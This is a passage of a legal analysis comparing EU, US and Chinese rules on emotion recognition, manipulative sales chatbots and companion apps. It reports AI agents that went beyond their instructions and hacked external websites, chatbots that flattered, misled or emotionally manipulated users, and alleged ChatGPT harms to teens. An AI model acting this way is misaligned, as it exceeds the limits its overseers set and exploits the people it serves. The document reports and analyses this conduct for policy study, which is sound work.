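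Gullibility isn't on the list either, although it was one of the traits in the notes that affected which users Williams and colleagues' model misled. The Commission describes disability as a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders someone's participation in society. That might include a severe addiction, but would not include an ordinary tendency to trust a chatbot.

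### When software counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data that results from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission counts data from faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats, EEG readings and keystrokes as biometric, but not the content of written text. A program that infers a customer's anger is therefore an emotion recognition system if it analyses how the customer types, but not if it analyses only the wording of a complaint.

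The system must also infer an emotion or intention, such as by concluding from a smile that someone is happy. Software that only counts a newsreader's smiles doesn't meet this condition. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so a device that warns a sleepy driver is not covered. The Commission otherwise interprets emotions broadly, and a company can't avoid the rules by calling the anger its software detects an "attitude".

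The definition depends on the system's purpose rather than its accuracy, so a company can't avoid the rules by saying that its emotion detector is inaccurate.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban applies whether or not a system causes harm, because employees and students are in a weak position to object. The European Commission interprets the ban as also covering job applicants and people on probation. A call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, though it may track its customers' emotions under the rules for high-risk systems. Employers may use emotion recognition for employees' personal training if human resources staff do not see the results and the results cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

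In education, the ban covers systems that infer students' interest or attention, even if the aim is to help them learn. A school could not use the emotionally responsive version of AutoTutor, which detected boredom and frustration partly from posture and facial features. A student could choose to use an emotion-reading language app on her own, but her school could not require it. The school could use a tutor that detected confusion only from the content of typed answers, which is not biometric data.

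There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be medical devices with the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. Employers can't use these exceptions to monitor general stress or look for burnout or depression. They could monitor stress where a lapse would be dangerous, such as around heavy machinery, but couldn't use the results to judge employees' performance.

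This is much stricter than the Act's approach to manipulation. Employees do not have to prove harm, but the rule also excludes some tools that might help them or their students. The case for such a strict rule is partly that it is hard to refuse an employer or a school, so it is weaker when someone freely chooses a tutor at home.

### High-risk status and the duty to inform

Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal, but the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the systems work, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible, among other duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, a system on the market by then will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch emotion-reading products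 before the deadline and then avoid major design changes.

Whether a companion app is classified as high-risk can depend on the signals it uses. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that language-based companions are not specifically high-risk, but that one intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls may be. An app could therefore become high-risk by adding a feature that infers emotions from users' voices, even if the companion's personality and objective stayed the same.

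Article 50(3) already requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explain that people must receive this information no later than their first exposure. The duty applies whether the system analyses people live or from a recording. In one example, a message before a computer game starts tells the player that the game will record her face to capture her emotions. The duty does not cover certain systems that police may lawfully use to detect, prevent or investigate crimes.

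The deployer doesn't have to explain in the notice why it wants to know people's emotions, although data protection law separately requires it to provide that information. Giving notice also doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. A customer who is told only that an assistant analyses her voice doesn't know whether it will use the result to calm her down or to raise the price. A notice that mentions only emotion recognition is therefore much less useful than the warnings in Smith and colleagues' experiment, which identified suspicious replies and the hidden aim they might serve.

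### One sales assistant in five versions

Suppose the photo-editing company sells in the EU and considers five versions of its sales assistant.

| What the assistant does | Main position under the AI Act | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Infers a customer's hesitation from typed words | Not emotion recognition, but the manipulation bans apply | When an unwanted sale causes significant harm |
| Infers it from typing rhythm | Probably high-risk emotion recognition, with a duty to inform | Whether one pause is biometric data, and whether hesitation is an emotion or intention |
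| Infers it from a customer's voice | Probably high-risk emotion recognition, with a duty to inform | Whether a speech model counts if it never labels an emotion |
| Infers an employee's hesitation from his voice | Probably banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Whether hesitation counts, and what happens when staff are recorded incidentally |
| Secretly times prices to a customer's mood | Manipulation, banned if significant harm is likely | How large the harm must be |

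The assistant that uses only typed words is subject to the fewest duties. Its provider must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty to disclose emotion recognition doesn't apply, even if a customer writes that she has just lost her job and feels desperate, which reveals far more about her than a pause would. The definition of emotion recognition depends on how a system collects evidence about a person, which is a poor guide to how much that evidence could help someone manipulate them.

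In the version that uses typing rhythm, the company would need to decide whether hesitation counts as an emotion or intention. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises care in making such classifications. The Act's preamble does not list hesitation as an emotion, but the list is not exhaustive, and the European Commission gives impatience and interest as examples. A prediction that the customer is about to leave without buying could also count as an inference about her intentions.

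In the original example, the customer waited forty seconds before sending her message. That delay alone might reveal too little about her typing rhythm to be biometric data, but a detailed record of her speed, pauses and corrections would probably qualify. The assistant could also use her keystrokes to guess her gender and personalise its advertising. This would be biometric categorisation, which carries the same duty to inform as emotion recognition. According to the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, it would not be high-risk, because gender is not one of the sensitive characteristics that trigger this status.

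A voice assistant that converts speech to text and discards the recording before making any inference is in much the same legal position as the typed version. An assistant that scores the customer's tone for hesitation is probably an emotion recognition system. A model that processes sound directly is harder to classify, because it may respond to a doubtful tone without labelling it. The company could argue that the model's purpose is conversation, but that argument would be weak if the company advertised the model's ability to detect doubt or had trained it to offer discounts when it detected doubt.

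The fourth version listens to the company's own salespeople and prompts them when they sound unsure. If hesitation counts as an emotion or intention, the ban on emotion recognition at work applies even though the prompts are meant to help. The company might instead try to analyse only the customer's voice. The European Commission accepts that some systems, such as those that look for aggression in a football crowd, unavoidably pick up staff too. It places these systems outside the ban if employees are not the target, but deployers must use safeguards and make sure that employees don't suffer as a result. In a call centre, an obvious safeguard would be to record the customer and the employee on separate audio channels.

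If the fifth version infers mood from a customer's voice, keeping this secret breaches the duty to inform, even if the price doesn't change. That duty does not apply if it infers mood only from typed words. In either case, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits the practice only if significant harm is likely. Charging someone $15 a month instead of $12 because she is in a buying mood costs her $36 a year, which is probably too little to count as significant harm. Using the same method to sell an expensive loan to someone who can't repay it could easily cause enough harm.

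### Data protection and Budapest Bank

No authority appears to have announced a fine under the AI Act's bans on manipulation or emotion recognition by early December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's amendment lets the AI Office, part of the Commission, fine the companies it supervises and requires it to publish its decisions. Until there are such cases, the most useful precedent for a sales assistant comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers all personal data, including typed messages.

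In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros. The bank had used software to analyse recordings of customer-service calls, estimate callers' emotions and help decide whom to call back. Customers knew that the bank recorded their calls, but it had not properly told them that it analysed their voices. The bank relied on its legitimate interests, a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's interests and rights do not outweigh the company's. The authority found that the bank had not weighed those interests properly and had not given customers an effective way to object.

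Under the decision, the bank had to justify the analysis and tell customers about it, regardless of whether the software worked well, manipulated anyone or caused significant harm. These duties applied even though calling back a dissatisfied customer may well be good service. The same reasoning would apply to a sales assistant that used recorded calls to identify hesitant customers.

The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely. As the European Commission points out, the AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require unique identification. A voice recording used only to infer irritation can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act without receiving the GDPR's special protection. The company would still need a legal basis for using the recording and would have to tell customers what it was for.

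Data protection authorities can also act against companion apps. In 2025, Italy's authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for failings that included using people's data without a proper legal basis and having inadequate age checks. The fine was not for emotional manipulation. The GDPR is better suited to controlling what a company collects and infers than to judging whether a particular reply pressured someone, so a company that complies with it may still run a manipulative chatbot.

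### Unfair selling and dark patterns

Consumer law deals more directly with what a seller says. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision she would not otherwise take. Even true information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. The European Commission acknowledges that consumer law does not require significant harm.

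The directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush the consumer. In the photo-editing case, the chatbot's deadline is therefore illegal if the discount does not really end tonight, even though each customer loses only a small amount. This is true whether the chatbot adapted the claim to the customer's hesitation or displayed it to everyone. An honest discount is usually legal, unless other features of the conversation make it misleading or aggressive.

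The directive could also apply to a companion app that manipulates people into staying. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission treated the decision to continue using a service as a commercial decision. An authority would need to show that a reply was unfair and likely to affect the average user, but would not have to link it to serious psychological injury.

The Consumer Rights Directive also requires online sellers to tell consumers before a purchase if they have personalised the price through automated decision-making. The fifth version of the assistant secretly bases the price on the user's mood, so it would probably breach this rule even if the extra cost was only $3. The rule is less helpful if the price stays the same and the assistant only waits for a weak moment to mention the product.

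Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. People often call such designs dark patterns. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and distributes it to the public, such as a social network or marketplace, so a photo-editing company's own sales website would not qualify. The article also excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. It therefore adds little protection against an ordinary sales chatbot, although it could matter for manipulative platform designs that those two laws don't cover.

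The Commission proposed a broader reform, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so the proposal has no legal force and may change considerably.

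The proposed Digital Fairness Act includes prohibitions on manipulative design and rules on addictive features, personalised pricing and AI agents that act on people's behalf. Rules for agents that shop for consumers may not protect them from chatbots that sell to them. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome significant advances in the proposal but leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

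In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Her objection applies especially to live adaptation, because users can't easily find out what a chatbot would have said if they had sounded more confident, whereas they can compare one website's buttons with another's. She also reports the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses each year, including the value of lost time. That figure covers the whole package, so it does not show the losses from manipulation by chatbots.

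### Rosenberg's ban and the case for a harm threshold

Rosenberg wants regulators to ban feedback loops that optimise persuasion, without waiting for proof of significant harm. This would stop a company from using a customer's live reactions to find the argument most likely to sell her something. The AI Act bans much less, since it allows such a loop unless it uses a prohibited technique and is likely to cause significant harm.

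The best reason for his approach is that evidence of harm often comes late and is hard to interpret. The effects of a companion app may take months to appear, and an authority has to separate them from the effects of everything else in a user's life. Inspecting the system can be easier, since an auditor could check whether its training rewards sales, whether it receives customers' reactions, and whether it uses them to choose sales tactics. A ban of this kind would also cover the company that takes $144 each from 100,000 people, even if none of them suffers significant harm.

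Optimised persuasion is difficult to separate from useful conversation. If a customer says a software product is too expensive, an honest assistant should be able to tell her about a cheaper plan. A broad ban on optimised persuasion could also prohibit a helpline from adjusting its arguments to persuade a smoker to quit, while not covering a false countdown timer shown to every visitor. No experiment has yet isolated how much live adaptation adds to a chatbot's influence, so lawmakers can't say how much manipulation such a ban would prevent.

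The harm threshold avoids many of these problems, but it can be too permissive. For example, the European Commission says the ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Susser and colleagues would still see some harm in bypassing the smoker's judgement, even if a large enough benefit might justify it. The provider could also simply tell the smoker about the technique and ask whether she wants it. The Commission treats informed consent as important elsewhere in its guidelines, and the benefit to her health is a poor reason for leaving it out here.

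The size of the penalties helps to explain why the AI Act's bans have such strict conditions. A company that breaks one of them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission cites these fines as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly. That is reasonable for the most severe penalties, but it doesn't mean that less harmful manipulation should be legal. Consumer law already prohibits false deadlines even when they don't cause significant harm, and it can deal with many other cases of manipulation in the same way.

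The current rules are hardest to apply when a company secretly times a genuine offer to a moment of weakness. For example, the photo-editing chatbot might hold back a discount until the customer sounds tired. The discount is real, the loss is small, and the AI Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. General consumer law might cover this, but the outcome would be uncertain.

A narrower ban than Rosenberg's could prohibit companies from secretly using signs of distress, fatigue or dependence to choose or time a sales appeal. It would still allow tutors, helplines and answers to ordinary objections, and authorities would not have to prove significant harm. The ban should cover typed words as well as voices and faces, because despair is at least as easy to exploit when a customer writes about it as when it shows in their voice. Enforcement would be harder for text, because a language model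 can respond to despair without any component that detects it. Authorities would therefore have to examine the system's instructions and training, and test how its offers change when a customer seems vulnerable.

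## Law in the United States and China

European Union law mostly limits how companies may read people's emotions. New York and China also require the makers of companion chatbots to look for signs that a user is in danger. The United States has both kinds of rule. A 2025 Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state, while New York requires companion apps to make a reasonable effort to detect suicidal thoughts.

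### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for customer service or office work, most video game characters, and simple voice assistants.

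An operator may offer such a chatbot in California only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol and refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The law doesn't specify how to detect such thoughts, but an operator can't make the referral without detecting them.

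The operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must always make this disclosure and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell every user that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and repeat this every three hours. The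 attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, which goes to a suicide prevention fund.

New York's law arguably would not cover an assistant that asks about feelings only when the user brings them up, even if people confide in it every night. California's law would be more likely to cover it, because its definition depends on what the chatbot can do. Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that neither definition makes clear how far the law applies to general-purpose chatbots.

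Both laws penalise operators for failing to refer a suicidal user but not for making unnecessary referrals, so operators have good reason to use a very sensitive detector. That is sensible if the detector only triggers a hotline number on the screen. But if the operator stores the detector's results, it will also have a list of users flagged as suicidal, most of whom may be in no danger.

From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without any information that identifies users. That figure will be hard to interpret, since a high number could mean that many users were in distress or that the detector was oversensitive. An earlier version of the bill would also have made operators report how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide, according to a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. That count would have been much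 more informative about the chatbot's behaviour, but the final law does not require it.

### Bans on prolonging a relationship

An earlier version of SB 243 also banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to another analysis from the California Legislature, but the final version does not. California therefore regulates what a chatbot discloses and how it responds to a crisis, but not whether its objective is to keep people talking.

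Washington and Oregon went further in March 2026. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 also regulate the design of chatbots and the ways they increase engagement. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho and Nebraska have also passed companion chatbot laws in 2026.

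The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, in the version that reached the bill's final stages, requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The requirement covers chatbots directed to minors and users whom the operator knows to be minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the examples of imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

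A companion that told a 15-year-old it would suffer if she logged off would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a companion that only hints that it has more to say, although De Freitas and colleagues found that such hints kept adults talking longest. An authority would have to show that the hint prolonged an emotional relationship and not just a conversation. But it would not have to prove significant harm, which the EU's AI Act requires.

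Injured users can sue under Washington's consumer protection law. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* explains that a court can award up to three times the actual damages, but the increase cannot exceed $25,000. The rule on manipulative engagement does not protect adults.

These laws also differ in how much they encourage operators to learn their users' ages. California's stricter duties apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company may have fewer duties if it avoids finding out. Washington reduces this problem by also covering chatbots aimed at minors. China requires providers to identify minors, which means collecting more information about all users.

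### Voices, faces and brain signals

State biometric laws restrict some of the signals a conversational system might use. Under the best known, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must get written consent before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the data. The company must destroy the data when the original purpose has been met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for violations.

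The law was designed for data that can identify a person. It may cover software that maps a customer's face to detect a frown, but it probably doesn't cover software that measures only the loudness and pace of her voice, because those measurements wouldn't identify her. The EU's definition of emotion recognition is better suited to the voice software.

California and Colorado added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's definition covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, so it would include the EEG readings that the tutor NeuroChat used to estimate engagement. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so a headset that only estimates boredom could fall outside the law.

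None of these laws treats the meaning of a typed message as biometric or neural data. New York's companion law defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include software that interprets emotion in text, but it uses the term only to describe what an AI companion may contain and sets no separate limits on such software.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a law that long predates chatbots. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

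The photo-editing company's false deadline would be a straightforward case of deception. If the chatbot honestly described a discount but waited until the customer sounded tired, the FTC would probably have to argue that the timing was unfair, and the company would reply that she could have said no.

Small individual losses would be less of an obstacle than under the AI Act. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the agency could count all 100,000 customers who each lost $144. Companion apps would be harder to challenge, because the same statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A case against an app that makes people feel guilty for leaving would be stronger with evidence of wasted money or damage to health.

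In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to children, how they made money from engagement, and what they did with information from conversations. These questions cover what the feedback loop is meant to achieve and how its signals are later used, and only the companies can answer them fully. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. It appears to have published no findings from the inquiry by early December 2026.

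The FTC began a second investigation after several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked external websites. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI companies over dangers to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC sent subpoenas to both companies in October. The subpoenas are legal demands for information and do not show what the agency concluded about companion chatbots.

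### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can enforce similar consumer laws. On 14 October 2026, those of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also accused the company of lying about ChatGPT's safety and described the chatbot as a "fake friend" that coached people to commit suicide.

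OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. It said no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards.

The allegations are unproved and combine claims that need different evidence. A state could try to show that OpenAI deceived customers about safety by comparing the company's public statements with the results of its own tests. Showing that OpenAI engineered agreeableness to exploit trust would require records of what the company trained the model to do and why. OpenAI has publicly described the overly flattering GPT-4o update as a mistake.

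Florida had already sued OpenAI in June when the eight states filed their suits, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. The states' suits followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If the states win, companies will have more reason to avoid flattering vulnerable users, but also to monitor conversations for signs of vulnerability.

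### China's measures on human-like AI

China has the most detailed rules on emotional interaction with chatbots. Five government agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They do not cover customer service, education or work assistants that involve no such interaction, so they would not apply to the photo-editing chatbot.

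Under Article 8, a provider may not flatter or indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Under Article 10, replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction may not be a goal of the service.

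Several duties depend on the provider assessing the user's condition. Providers must promptly identify safety risks to users while protecting users' privacy. If a provider finds that a user is in an extreme emotional state, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must ask for that person's details at registration.

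A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI. It must also give every user a time reminder after every two hours of continuous use. California requires break reminders every three hours, but only for users known to be minors.

Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the interaction to obstruct the exit. This would prohibit, for adults as well as children, most of the clingy replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected. However, someone who types "I should really get to bed" may not have used a recognised keyword, so a provider might argue that she hadn't asked to leave.

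China's fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and 200,000 yuan for violations that harm someone's life or health. New York could seek more than the higher amount for three days of violations. But Chinese authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop the service, which would cost a popular app far more than the fine.

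Some companies withdrew companion products around the time the rules took effect. Maynard (2026), in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, reports that Tencent removed the companions built on its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and that ByteDance and Alibaba scheduled removals from their own apps for 15 July. Removing a companion prevents it from manipulating users, but also takes away any comfort they got from it.

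### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), the draft published on 27 December 2025, required more explicit monitoring of users' emotions.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reading users | Providers must be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and dependence | Providers must promptly identify safety risks |
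| Clear talk of suicide | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must give suitable help and alert a contact |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Leaving | No obstruction by emotional companionship services | No obstruction by any service the measures cover |
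| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Under the final measures, providers still need to read users' emotions. A provider can't calm a user in an extreme emotional state without recognising that state, and Article 10 still requires providers to be able to warn users about dependence. But the measures no longer explicitly require providers to assess emotions and dependence, so a provider that missed a slow increase in a user's dependence could more easily say that it had not discovered the problem.

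Singer and Sheehan report that the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had objected to the human takeover because a stranger suddenly appearing in a private conversation might make a suicidal person feel worse. The final rule avoids that problem but can still cause harm if the emergency contact is the person the user fears.

The change to the rule on training data makes it much easier for companies to follow. Singer and Sheehan had expected this, since almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations. Under the final text, a provider may still need consent to train on a message about depression, because health information is usually sensitive, but not to train on an ordinary chat about dinner. The provider therefore has to determine which messages are sensitive, which gives it another reason to analyse what users write.

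The measures now refer to "continuing" emotional interaction, but it is still hard to tell when a general-purpose chatbot is engaged in it. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a member of the committee that drafts China's technical standards on the subject. A dialogue would count if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises emotion, the results affect its output, and it uses a structured style of empathy. The first two conditions, which come close to defining a feedback loop, would be much easier to check in an app with a separate emotion detector than in a language model without one.

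### A distress signal and its other uses

An operator that must detect distress to protect a user also obtains information that it could use against her. Suppose a companion app detects at one in the morning that a user is probably suicidal. The operator must show her a crisis line, and its marketing software could use the same result to time an offer of longer conversations for a monthly fee. The offer might be honest, and she might even be grateful for the conversations, but the operator would be profiting from a signal that the law required it to detect.

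The most direct remedy is to limit what the operator may use the signal for. Neither California's nor New York's companion law does this. However, the duties in California's law, SB 243, add to those under other laws, and the state's general privacy law requires larger businesses to keep their use of personal data proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to a compatible purpose they have disclosed. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is stronger because it covers health information that a company infers from other data and requires consent to collect it for anything beyond what is necessary for a service the user has requested.

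China's measures partly limit the purposes for which a provider may use conversation data. Unless a law provides otherwise, the provider may not give the data to third parties without the user's clear consent. It also may not train on sensitive personal information without separate consent. These rules would stop the app from selling a list of distressed users to an advertiser without their consent. They do not specifically forbid the app's own marketing software from using the finding that a user is distressed to make her an offer, although the ban on emotional manipulation might, if the offer led her into an unreasonable decision that harmed her interests.

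Another way to prevent misuse is to keep safety data away from commercial systems. One team would run the detector, and the software that chooses offers could not access the detector's results. China's measures require access controls to protect users' conversations from security breaches, but neither they nor the two American laws require this kind of internal barrier.

Separation also works less well for a language model than for a conventional database. An operator can keep the label "suicidal" out of its marketing software, but the model that writes the reply must receive the user's message. If the same model also makes sales offers, the operator should switch them off for the rest of the conversation once the detector finds a danger.

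Deleting the signal soon after use would reduce both misuse and the damage from a leak. China's measures let users delete their chat histories but also require providers to keep legally required network logs. Illinois's biometric law has a firmer deletion rule, though it would not cover a typed confession. SB 243 keeps users' identities out of the annual reports but does not require operators to delete anything. Deleting a conversation after a model has been trained on it also does not undo what the model learned.

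| Safeguard against misuse | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on purpose | No | No | Partly, for sharing and training |
| Separate safety and commercial data | No | No | No, only general access controls |
| Deletion | No | No | At the user's request |
| Outside check | No, only annual reports | No | Safety assessments, reviewed by regulators |

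The last row matters because outsiders can't tell whether a company that promises to use the signal only for safety keeps its promise. The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary of the results, but the final law doesn't. In China, a provider must assess its companion service and report to the provincial authority when the service launches, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider identifies people in extreme situations and how it responds. The required topics don't specifically include what else the provider does with the results of that identification.

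An auditor could check this without reading every conversation. Suppose an app flagged 10,000 conversations for distress last year, and the auditor compares them with 10,000 unflagged conversations of similar length and at similar times of day. If the app made a sales offer in 900 of the flagged conversations and 400 of the others, distressed users were more than twice as likely to receive one. The difference might have an innocent explanation, such as people in financial trouble asking about a cheaper plan, but the company would have to provide that explanation. The auditor could also send the chatbot test messages that differed only in how desperate the user sounded, which would reveal differences in treatment that arise inside the language model.

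Such an audit requires records, so it conflicts with immediate deletion. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the flags and offers for a fixed period, with access limited to the safety team and the auditor, and then delete them. Users who want to sue under SB 243 may also need the records and should be able to get their own before they are deleted.
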